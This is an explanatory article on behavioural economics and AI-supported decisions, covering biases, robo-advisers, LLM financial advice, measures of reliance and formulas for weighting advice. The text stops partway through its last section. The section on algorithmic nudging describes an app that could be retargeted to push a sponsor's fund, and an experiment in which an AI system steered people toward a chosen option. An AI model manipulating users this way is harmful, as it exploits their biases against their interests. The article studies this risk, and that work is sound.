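# Behavioural economics and AI-supported decision-making: where automated advice can mislead people

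## Automated advice and the basics of behavioural economics

Behavioural economics is the study of how people actually decide about money, risk and time, and where their decisions differ from those standard economic theory predicts. It grew largely out of psychology experiments in the 1970s, and its findings now inform finance, insurance and public policy. They are also relevant to the newer situation of people making decisions with a computer's help. Automated advice is a score, recommendation or conversation that software produces for someone who still makes the final decision. The term does not cover software that decides alone, such as a bank's system that blocks a card payment.

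Automated advice comes in several forms. A judge who is deciding on bail may see a risk score, say 7 out of 10, which summarises how likely the defendant is to miss the court date but doesn't recommend a decision. An online shop's recommendation goes further and suggests an action, such as buying a particular kettle. A robo-adviser, which is an automated investment service, asks a client about her age, her income and how she would feel about a 20% drop in her savings. It then proposes a whole portfolio, perhaps 60% shares and 40% bonds, which she can accept with one click. A chatbot's advice develops over a conversation. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. If someone describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether to apologise, the answer depends on her account of the quarrel, and she can argue with the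 chatbot until the answer changes.

The advice is much harder to evaluate in some of these cases than in others. If the judge releases the defendant, the court will find out whether he comes back, but nobody may ever find out whether the apology was a good idea. So we need some standard of a good decision before we ask whether advice misleads people.

### Two benchmarks of good judgement

Economists mostly use two standards of rationality: expected utility for preferences and Bayes' rule for beliefs (Bini, Cong and colleagues, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, 2025).

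Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. To apply expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total:

expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Utility need not rise in proportion to money. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of an 85% chance of winning $1,000, which is worth $850 on average. A large majority of people would rather have $800 for sure. Under expected utility theory, this preference is not a mistake, because a person may value the first few hundred dollars more than the last few hundred. The theory allows people to like or dislike risk, as long as their choices are consistent.

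Bayes' rule governs how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief:

P(claim given evidence) = P(evidence given claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

A hypothetical program reads scans from 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have a certain disease. It flags 9 of those 10, along with 89 of the 990 healthy patients. Of the 98 flagged patients, 9 are ill, so a flagged patient has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A doctor who thinks the chance is 90% because the program catches nine cases in ten has left out how rare the disease is.

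A bias is a systematic departure from a benchmark like these. Random slips tend to cancel out over many people, whereas a bias pushes most of them the same way. The benchmarks have their critics. Under substitution, one of the axioms behind expected utility, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. People often break this axiom, and Kahneman and Tversky note considerable disagreement over whether they ought to obey it. Every analysis of rational choice also includes two other requirements, dominance and invariance. Dominance means that if one option is at least as good as another in all respects and better in some, a person should choose it over the other. Invariance means that her choice should not depend on how the options are described.

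### The paired gambles

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk, showed how easily people violate invariance, even though the principle sounds too obvious to need stating. Each participant got one of two problems. In the gain version, you receive 1,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of 1,000 more and a sure 500 more. In the loss version, you receive 2,000 and then choose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500.

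| Version | Choice | What you end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (start with 1,000) | Gamble | 2,000 or 1,000, with even chances |
| Gain (start with 1,000) | Sure thing | 1,500 |
| Loss (start with 2,000) | Gamble | 2,000 or 1,000, with even chances |
| Loss (start with 2,000) | Sure thing | 1,500 |

The final amounts are identical. Yet most people take the sure thing in the gain version and gamble in the loss version.

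No set of utilities for final wealth can produce both choices. Preferring the sure thing requires u(1,500) to be greater than ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000), and preferring the gamble requires it to be smaller. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people value changes from a reference point, usually whatever they have at that moment, and give little weight to total wealth. People therefore leave the initial bonus out of the comparison and see a gain in one version and a loss in the other. They tend to play safe with gains and take risks to avoid losses.

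Separate groups answered the two versions in 1979, which raises the question of whether the same person would reverse their choice. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put both versions, along with 15 other problems from the original paper, to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The sums were hypothetical and scaled to local incomes. The difference between the gain and loss versions appeared in all 19 countries, but most effects in the study were smaller than in 1979, and individuals varied considerably. Averaged over the 13 pairs of problems they compared, about 47% of paired answers fitted prospect theory and violated expected utility theory, while about 44% were compatible with both.

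Li and Feldman (2025) got a similar result from a close variant with American participants in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*. Of 250 people, 84% preferred a sure gain of $100 to an even chance of $200. Of another 254 people, 56% preferred an even chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $100. Since only a modest majority preferred the gamble when facing a loss, anyone designing advice around that preference should expect many users not to share it.

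A reversal like this may look harmless, since neither choice is bad taken alone. But it can cost money. Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Seventy-three per cent took the sure gain along with the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The popular combination is a dominated option because, at the same odds, it leaves people $10 worse off whether they win or lose. Software is good at doing this addition for people. When Kahneman and Tversky showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one.

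### Some common biases

The gambles illustrate *framing*, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. A shopper may buy a yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat". The best-known test is about a disease that threatens 600 lives. In Kahneman and Tversky's study, 72% of 152 people favoured a programme that would save 200 people for sure over a gamble on saving everyone. Only 22% of another group of 155 favoured the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die for sure. People who answer both versions within a few minutes still contradict themselves, and still find both answers appealing after someone points out the contradiction.

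*Loss aversion* is the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy a gain of the same size. For example, a homeowner may refuse a fair offer because it is less than she paid. Kahneman and Tversky describe a sample of undergraduates, most of whom would not risk $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30, which is at the high end of estimates. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, meaning that a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain.

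*Anchoring* happens when a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even if the number has little to do with the question. A jacket at £90 looks cheap beside a crossed-out price of £200, whatever the jacket is worth. *Default effects* are the tendency to stay with the option that applies if people do nothing. Many employees keep paying into a pension at the rate their employer set on the first day, and would have kept a different rate just as readily. Both effects can arise in automated advice without anyone intending it, since a judge sees a risk score before deciding, and a client gets a robo-adviser's proposed portfolio by clicking "accept".

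*Limited attention* means that people take in only part of the information in front of them. A traveller may compare two fares carefully but miss the baggage fee on the last page. *Overconfidence* is being more certain than one's record justifies. A driver who is "90% certain" each evening of arriving by six, but is late one evening in three, is overconfident. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to trust it more readily. Someone who already wants a particular car reads the glowing reviews to the end and skims the complaints. She can do the same with a chatbot by asking only for the car's good points.

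The adviser can be biased as well as the user. Bini and colleagues find some of the same patterns in language models' answers.

### Measuring how much people follow advice

Researchers usually measure the use of advice with a three-step experiment. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate. Finally, she gives a second estimate, which can be the same as her first, and sometimes earns money for accuracy. She makes her first estimate before seeing the advice because she might otherwise anchor on it, and researchers couldn't tell what she would have thought on her own.

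The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and her final estimate is 120. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20/40 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had moved to 140.

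The measure has some limitations. A participant who reacts against the advice and drops to 90 has a weight of −0.25. Researchers usually record that as 0, which groups her with the people who ignored the advice and slightly raises the average. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. An average of 0.5 could mean that everybody moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the participants adopted it fully and the other half ignored it. The formula also works only for numbers, so it can be used for a price forecast but not for the question about the quarrel with the sister.

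*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets of this kind, with 17,296 participants. Most of the experiments seem to have used human advisers, though a few used algorithms. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.39. The researchers take 0.5 as a rational reference point because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error, though the best weight depends on how accurate each estimate is. By that standard, people rely too much on their own first estimate. The true average may be even lower, because the researchers found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished.

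The weight participants gave to advice depended on how the experimenters described the adviser. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested poor quality, for instance a novice. They moved 37% for a neutral description, such as "another participant", and 48% for one that suggested high quality, such as an expert or the average of many people's estimates. In Bailey and colleagues' combined analysis, the description was the only factor that still mattered after accounting for the other two, payment for accuracy and whether the question had a definite answer. The difference between the poor-quality and neutral descriptions is uncertain, because it was statistically significant in the combined analysis but Bailey and colleagues treat the two as equal in their discussion. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, although very few of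 the studies included children or people over 65.

When participants had no useful information about the adviser, they moved about 55% of the way toward the advice on uncertain or subjective matters, such as stock forecasts, but 35% on questions with one correct answer.

Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that the label given to an adviser can sway people by itself, which can mislead them when the label is wrong. The paper comes close to saying that people respond to an adviser's reputation and not to its actual accuracy, but the data don't support that stronger claim. When analysed on its own, accuracy did predict how much weight people gave the advice. Bailey and colleagues left it out of the combined analysis because they could code it for only 35% of their results.

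### Faults in the advice and faults in its use

The weight of advice measures how far somebody moved towards the advice, not whether she should have moved. The participant who went from 100 to 120 after advice of 140 has a weight of 0.5 whatever the true answer is. If the true answer is 140, the advice was perfect and she moved only halfway towards it. If it is 100, her first estimate was right and the advice made her answer worse. Her final answer is wrong by 20 in both cases.

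The remedies differ. If the true answer is 140, better software would not have helped her, because the error was in how she used it. This is under-reliance, which means rejecting all or part of advice that is right. If the true answer is 100, the original error was in the software's advice, and she added to it by accepting part of that advice, which is over-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. This is hard because the user seldom knows at the time whether the advice is right.

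Automated advice can be faulty because the system is inaccurate or biased, or because its owner may profit from a particular answer. Users can also give the advice too much weight, for instance when the system is described in impressive terms, or too little when the description is unimpressive.

When framing affects a decision, it is harder to tell whether to blame the wording or the reader. Suppose a chatbot tells one patient that 90% of people survive an operation and tells another that 10% die of it. Both statements are true and would pass a test of accuracy, but the two patients may still choose differently.

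## How advice systems use behavioural economics to help people decide

Whoever writes a chatbot's description of an operation has to choose a wording, and that choice will affect some patients. A pension website has to list its funds in some order. Choice architecture is economists' term for how options are presented, including their order, wording and default. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour without removing options or changing prices much. Enrolling new employees in a pension unless they opt out is a nudge, but a tax on sugary drinks is not, because it works through the price. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed using people's known biases in this way for their own good. Robo-advisers apply much the same idea to investing.

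### How a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser's opening questions cover the client's goals, time horizon and feelings about losses. Many people who invest without help buy whatever has recently risen in price, a habit called trend chasing. The questions give the client a better basis for choosing than recent price rises.

The software then puts her in a category and gives everyone in that category the same portfolio. This step helps with the trouble people have combining decisions. A saver who picks funds one at a time can end up with a dominated combination, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants did, but the software chooses the whole portfolio at once.

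Some services also use defaults. While others only recommend a portfolio, these services buy it unless the client objects. Many people leave their savings in cash for years because that is the default, and the same inertia keeps them invested when a service invests by default.

The last step is rebalancing. Suppose the client has £6,000 in shares and £4,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 30% while the bonds stay flat. Shares now make up £7,800 of her £11,800, or 66%, which is riskier than the 60% she agreed to. The software sells £720 of shares and buys bonds with the money to return to 60%. Without it, she might never have noticed the drift, because people have limited attention. An investor who chases trends would have bought more shares.

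Not all firms follow this pattern, and firms keep the details of their methods private. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, mention one robo-adviser that bases its recommendations mainly on goals and time horizon and gives little weight to the client's attitude to risk.

### Advice alone against advice carried out by default

A robo-adviser might help because its advice is good or because it saves the client from having to act. Lambrecht and colleagues separated the two in a ten-week experiment that began with 1,000 people in the UK. Each person first chose one of five lotteries, ranging from a sure 760 points to an even chance of 40 or 1,660 points. The choice gave the researchers a measure of risk aversion, γ, for a standard utility function, where w is wealth:

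u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

People who chose the sure thing got a γ of 3. Those who chose the riskiest lottery got 0, which means they care only about the average payout.

The 742 people who went on to the investment stage each had £50 of experimental money, and the researchers later paid 100 of them, picked at random, the value of their portfolios. One group invested unaided. A second group was shown every week a recommended portfolio calculated from each person's γ. For a third group, the software put the money into the recommended portfolio every week unless the participant overruled it.

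Asset A represented cash and lost 10% a week. Assets B and C were risky. Each week, one of three equally likely outcomes occurred. B returned 280% of the stake in the first outcome and C did so in the second; otherwise, each returned 10%. Splitting money equally between B and C therefore lowers the risk without lowering the average return. Asset D, introduced in week 7, returned 120%, 120% or 36%. It looks attractive but is a dominated option, because a mix of the other assets returns more in every outcome. Putting £40 in A and £30 each in B and C returns £123, £123 or £42, while putting £100 in D returns £120, £120 or £36.

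| Result | No adviser | Advice only | Advice carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up for the investment stage | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Held only cash in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Share of money in the dominated asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced B against C | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

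The prospect of robo-advice did not attract more people at the start, but the advice made a large difference afterwards. The result for asset D is the easiest to interpret, because nobody should buy D whatever their taste for risk. Advice cut the money invested in D by more than half, and carrying out the advice automatically had no detectable further effect. Some participants still insisted on buying D. One wrote to the researchers that it was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that they would overrule the software.

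The default mattered more for tasks that people had to keep doing, such as rebalancing. Part of that advantage came from the software doing these tasks itself. People in the default group could still change their portfolios, and in about 10% of weeks they moved to a worse one. They also strayed further from the advice after a week in which all the risky assets had lost money.

The last row of the table gives the loss in certainty equivalents. A portfolio's certainty equivalent is the sure sum its owner would value equally, given her γ. The loss is the gap between the certainty equivalents of the recommended portfolio and the one she held. Advice alone reduced the loss by £4.63 on average, and carrying it out by default reduced it by another £2.82.

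These sums need care because the researchers calculated both the advice and the benchmark from the same lottery choice, so anyone who followed the advice had a loss of zero by definition. If the lottery choice misrepresented someone and she sensibly overruled the software, the measure still counted that as a loss. Cash in the experiment also shrank by 10% a week, which made inaction far more costly than it is with real cash, and participants paid no fees. Lambrecht and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their size.

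*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), an earlier study of real investors, found that the benefits of a portfolio optimiser depended on who used it. An Indian brokerage firm had introduced the tool in 2015. It proposed a new mix of shares and let clients make all the necessary trades with one click. Clients who had held only a few stocks diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who were already well diversified mostly just traded more.

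D'Acunto and colleagues' 2018 working paper of the same title measures the tool's effect on clients' biases. One is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained value more readily than shares that have lost it. It fell by about 30% after clients used the tool, while trend chasing fell by only about 1%. Because clients might have changed their habits anyway around the time they tried the tool, the researchers compared people who used it during a promotional phone call with people the firm had called on the same day without getting an answer. The biases still fell more among the users, although the drop in volatility disappeared. This comparison is imperfect because the first group leaves out clients who answered but didn't want the tool.

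### Algorithmic nudging

The designers of a robo-adviser choose its default themselves, from what they know about inertia. Software can also find nudges by trial and error, which researchers call algorithmic nudging. Imagine a savings app with three versions of its monthly message. One mentions the holiday the user is saving for, another tells her what similar people put aside, and the last proposes a sum with a "confirm" button. At first the app sends the versions at random and records how much people save afterwards. Gradually it sends each user the version that has worked best for people who respond as she does, while still trying the others now and then. The rule is roughly this:

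send the version with the highest expected reward, given what the app knows about the user

The rule works for any reward the owner can measure. If the reward is the amount she saves, the app learns how to help her save. If the owner changes the reward to the commission on a sponsor's fund, the same code learns which message gets her to buy the fund. In both cases, she would see the same sort of friendly monthly message.

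Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed in 2020 that an AI system can steer people towards an option that is no better than the alternative. Their participants chose 100 times between two options, each of which paid out exactly 25 times. The system timed the payouts to make one option more popular. People would ordinarily choose each option about half the time, but the system got them to choose its target about 70% of the time. It used different patterns for people who explored both options and for people who stuck with the first one that paid. Few advisers control a user's rewards so completely, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how far a message could move anyone. But the system succeeded without a theory of human bias, so a company could exploit a weakness in its users without knowing what it was.

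Conversation gives advice systems more room to use behavioural economics. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) proposes chatbots that detect signs of bias in what a user writes and respond, for instance by offering to list the risks of an investment. It also recommends "helpful friction", small obstacles that make people stop and think. The consultancy acknowledges major risks concerning who sets the goals and how anyone would detect the influence.

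### Finding out what the user wants

Even an adviser with no sponsor has to learn what its user wants, and users often don't know or can't say. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) asked people at a university to play investors from short written stories, which conveyed each investor's preferences without listing them. A chatbot then asked questions to work out these preferences. It got about 80% right for a growth-seeker and for a cautious investor who wanted a steady income, close to a human expert's score. For a risk-taker who looked for undervalued companies, it got 53%, barely better than guessing, while the expert got 89%.

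Some errors started with the participants, who confused growth stocks (shares in companies that investors expect to grow quickly) with value stocks (shares that look cheap for what the company is worth). Some contradicted themselves, for example by asking for companies that sell non-essential goods but also for shares that don't rise and fall with the economy. When people were unsure or inconsistent, the chatbot was more likely to record preferences they hadn't expressed.

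The participants next discussed four stocks with a chatbot and ranked them. The researchers scored each ranking against an expert's, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. The average score was 0.48 when the chatbot had a mostly correct profile of the participant, 0.11 when it had no profile, and −0.23 when it had a poor one, so bad personalisation seems to have been worse than none. Yet participants rated the personalised and unpersonalised chatbots similarly on nearly every question.

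The study analysed only 60 people, and those who explained their preferences badly may also have been worse at ranking stocks. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model far behind today's. A current model would probably make fewer of these errors, but some clients would still contradict themselves.

When a client says little about herself, the model's tendencies may also affect its advice. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that, by default, Llama tended to give low-risk answers and GPT tended to give moderately aggressive ones.

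A model can also have all the relevant facts about a client and make little use of most of them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models the details of 1,000 invented clients and asked for a portfolio for each. The clients' ages, incomes, savings and debts varied independently, so the researchers could estimate which details drove the advice. The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the predictive weight for the amount GPT-4o put in shares, and 55% for the full GPT-5.4 model. Making the models search the web lowered these figures only to 81% and 51%, and made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client.

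Risk tolerance measures willingness to take risks, but a good adviser also considers capacity to take them. A 63-year-old who enjoys risk but needs her savings for a house next year has little capacity for it. Stated tolerance ought to count for a good deal, and Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone, but they object to letting a single answer decide so much.

People's answers to questions about risk are often unstable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,712 American households in which the same person answered a four-option question about risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Forty-one per cent chose a different option the second time. The financial crisis explains some of this, but in a European study with no crisis between surveys, about a third of people moved by two or more points on an eleven-point scale within six months.

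The researchers then asked seven recent language models to advise 800 of the households twice, changing only the risk answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by about 4 points at most.

Advice ought to move somewhat when the answer does. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much with a formula from the statistics of unreliable measurements:

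estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer, m is the answer predicted from her age, wealth and other facts, and λ is the share of the difference between them that should count towards the estimate of her attitude. The correlation between people's first and second answers is ρ, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts explain. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is 0.33, so an answer one level higher should raise the estimate by only a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. This result assumes that a model's advice when it is told to treat the answer as very reliable shows how it would use a perfect measurement. The excess would also be smaller if people's answers are more reliable than the American data suggest.

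### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Bakshi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to tell the model that answers to the risk question are unreliable. The advice became steadier, but the model now advised clients who had refused to take any risk to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%. This may correct a mistake if a client ticked the wrong box, but it overrides her wishes if she meant what she said.

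Asking a client about a changed answer works better than advising her straight away. In a scripted test, the model asked one follow-up question when a client's answer differed from her previous one. If she said she had picked the wrong option, the advice moved by only 1.9 points on average, compared with 33.5 points when the model didn't ask. If she said the change was deliberate, the advice still changed fully. Real clients will give vaguer replies than the scripted ones.

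Automated advice can be worth having even if it is imperfect. Robo-advisers usually charge less than 1%, while human advice is too expensive for many small savers. Clients can also ask software the same basic question repeatedly without embarrassment or an extra bill. Lambrecht and colleagues cite a field study by Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in which a bank lowered the minimum balance for its robo-adviser and more middle-class customers invested. Human advisers often share their clients' biases, and some earn commission on trades that the client doesn't need.

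Anyone who builds such a system still has to decide which choices to treat as mistakes. Buying asset D is a mistake by any standard. Keeping everything in cash may be a mistake for a person with a secure job and thirty years to retirement, but sensible for someone who expects to lose her job in the spring. The usual reply is that a nudge leaves her free to refuse, but that freedom is worth less when the nudge is a default, because defaults most affect people who don't get round to acting, and the default won't suit some of them.

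## When following machine advice is the right choice

A client who may refuse a robo-adviser's portfolio still has to decide whether she should. When advice is simply right or wrong, and the user either follows it or keeps her own answer, there are four cases:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

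Appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee a good answer, because a user who rejects wrong advice may still answer wrongly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with software that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the software is right, so they follow it in those cases and answer for themselves in the rest. Neither over-relies or under-relies on it, but Avery's accuracy rises only from 80% without the software to 82% with it, and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

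### Why following wrong advice need not be a mistake

The table sorts decisions by how they turned out, which the user can't know when she decides. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications. The software predicts that both borrowers will repay, and a bank employee follows its advice both times. One borrower repays and the other defaults. According to the table, the employee relied appropriately on the software in the first case and over-relied on it in the second.

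Fok and Weld prefer to judge the user's strategy rather than the outcome. They consider following advice appropriate when the user would expect the software to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the software is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow it when she is unsure, and that is still the right choice on the rare occasion when the software fails. By the same reasoning, someone who ignores excellent software on a hunch and turns out to be right was lucky.

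The software's track record shows only whether it or its user is more accurate on average. A user who relies on that alone can match the better of the two but never beat it. To do better, the user has to recognise the cases in which the software tends to fail. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. When the software's mistakes follow no pattern that a person could detect, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) say in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people should always follow the software if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate.

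Most experiments still grade people by outcomes, which are easier to record than expectations. Over many decisions, much of the luck averages out.

### How much weight to give a number

When the answer is a number, the user can also move her estimate part of the way towards the advice, and the weight of advice measures how far she moves it. The best weight depends on the standard deviation of her errors, h (roughly their typical size), the standard deviation of the advice's errors, a, and the correlation between the two sets of errors, r. The correlation measures how much the user and the advice tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

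Suppose that neither the user nor the software is biased, so that each one's errors average out to zero. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the software's. The average of its square is:

(1 − w)²·h² + w²·a² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·h·a

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

−2·(1 − w)·h² + 2·w·a² + 2·(1 − 2w)·r·h·a = 0

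Solving for w gives the best weight:

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

A user might estimate house prices with a typical error of £20,000 and get advice from software with a typical error of £10,000. The table shows, in thousands of pounds, her typical error after giving the advice different weights, including 0.39, the average weight that Bailey and colleagues found across experiments.

| Weight on the advice | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.5 |
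|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 20 | 20 |
| 0.39 | 12.8 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 (adopts it) | 10 | 10 |

If the errors are unrelated, the best weight for the software's estimate is 0.8, and the combined estimate is more accurate on average than either the user's or the software's. Weighting the two equally gives a less accurate result than copying the software. Equal weights are best only when the user and the software make errors of the same typical size.

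With a correlation (r) of 0.5, the best weight is 1, because her own estimate no longer adds anything useful. This happens whenever r equals a/h. Above that point the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which means moving past the advice, away from her own estimate. Few people would want to try this, since it only works if they know r quite precisely.

Users seldom know any of the three numbers, and they tend to misjudge them in predictable ways. If a user believes her typical error is 10 when it is really 20, the formula gives her a weight of 0.5. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2025) found this kind of overconfidence in a fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI.

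People also tend to overlook the correlation. A doctor may see a worrying blood test, then see that the software rates the patient as high-risk, and treat these as two separate warnings even though the software's score already includes the test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of such double counting. In the house-price example, a user who assumes that r is 0 when it is 0.5 chooses a weight of 0.8 and gets an error of 10.6, slightly worse than copying the software. If her typical error is instead 10 and the software's is 20, the best weight is 0, but she uses 0.2, and her error rises from 10 to 10.6. She would have done better without seeing the software's estimates, even though they contain real information about house prices.

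In Amin and colleagues' model, whether advice helps depends on how much of the software's information the user already has. If the overlap is small, advice helps even people who double count the shared information. If it is moderate, weak software makes their decisions worse, and only fairly accurate software improves them. If it is large, it is always best for either the person or the software to decide alone. The model also implies that if software keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, it will eventually do better without them. These results are theoretical, and applying them to a given job would require measuring the overlap there.

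Including a less accurate person can still be worthwhile if that person doesn't decide how much weight each judgement gets. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) tested teams in conditions where most of the machines outperformed people. Adding a person to a team of one or two machines always improved the team's performance. A statistical model combined the judgements, so nobody had to decide how far to trust the software.

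### Yes-or-no advice

On a yes-or-no question, a user can't move partway towards the AI's answer. Suppose she answers 200 such questions with an AI system that is right 75% of the time, and she rejects 20% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. She seems able to spot some of its errors.

- The AI is right on 150 questions. She follows it on 120 of them and rejects it on 30.
- The AI is wrong on 50 questions. She follows it on 35 of them and rejects it on 15.

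She overrode the AI 45 times and was right to do so only 15 times. With the 120 questions she got right by following it, that makes 135 correct answers out of 200, or 67.5%. If she had always followed the AI, she would have been right on 75%.

Overriding pays off when it corrects more errors than it introduces. If p is the AI's accuracy, this means:

(1 − p) × share of wrong answers rejected > p × share of right answers rejected

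If the software is 75% accurate, a user must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to do better than by always following its advice. At 95% accuracy, she must be more than 19 times as likely. Overriding therefore becomes harder to justify as the software improves, even if the user is just as good at spotting errors. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in experiments often fail to tell right advice from wrong.

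The user made 65 errors but would have made only 50 by accepting all the advice. Over-reliance still looks like her bigger problem, because she made 35 of her errors by accepting wrong advice and 30 by rejecting right advice, so a researcher might tell her to be more sceptical. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction.

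Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow an AI from whether they choose the right occasions. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who knows, for each question, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. They calculate how well this ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI as often as the participants did. If she still does better than the participants, they must have followed the AI on the wrong occasions.

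Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test and found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped. In another experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. This ideal is a demanding benchmark, because the main calculation in effect gives her the right answers to the same questions. Guo and colleagues report that a less generous version led to the same conclusions.

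### What the user knows and the software doesn't

The main reason to depart from good advice is private information, meaning facts about the case that the user knows but the software doesn't have. For example, a café owner might use software that forecasts the day's lunch sales from past sales and the weather. On an ordinary Tuesday, it forecasts 200 lunches, while she guesses 160. A week later it forecasts 200 again, but she knows that a conference next door will bring 100 extra customers, so she guesses 260.

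Suppose the conference is the only thing she knows that the software doesn't, and her guesses are otherwise much less reliable than its forecasts. She should expect 200 lunches on the first Tuesday and 300 on the second. If she splits the difference both times, she gets 180 and 230. Her first estimate is too low because she departed from the forecast without a reason, and her second is too low because she didn't adjust the forecast enough for the conference.

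Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this habit naive advice weighting. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), they asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. Participants tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, using much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The formula for the best weight doesn't justify the habit, because it gives one weight for questions of the same kind, and a day with a conference next door raises a different kind of question.

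In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which facts the algorithm took into account. This reduced participants' error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how the algorithm used those facts. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut the error by 34%.

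*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that firms ask people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it lacks, instead of asking them for a forecast of their own. The café owner would answer 0 on the first Tuesday and 100 on the second. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error.

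All this assumes that the information is private. If the café's software already has the conference in its calendar, adding 100 lunches counts the same customers twice. That may be why knowing which facts the algorithm used helped participants.

### What the usual measures leave out

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on how to measure reliance. In 20 of the experiments, participants answered both before and after seeing the advice.

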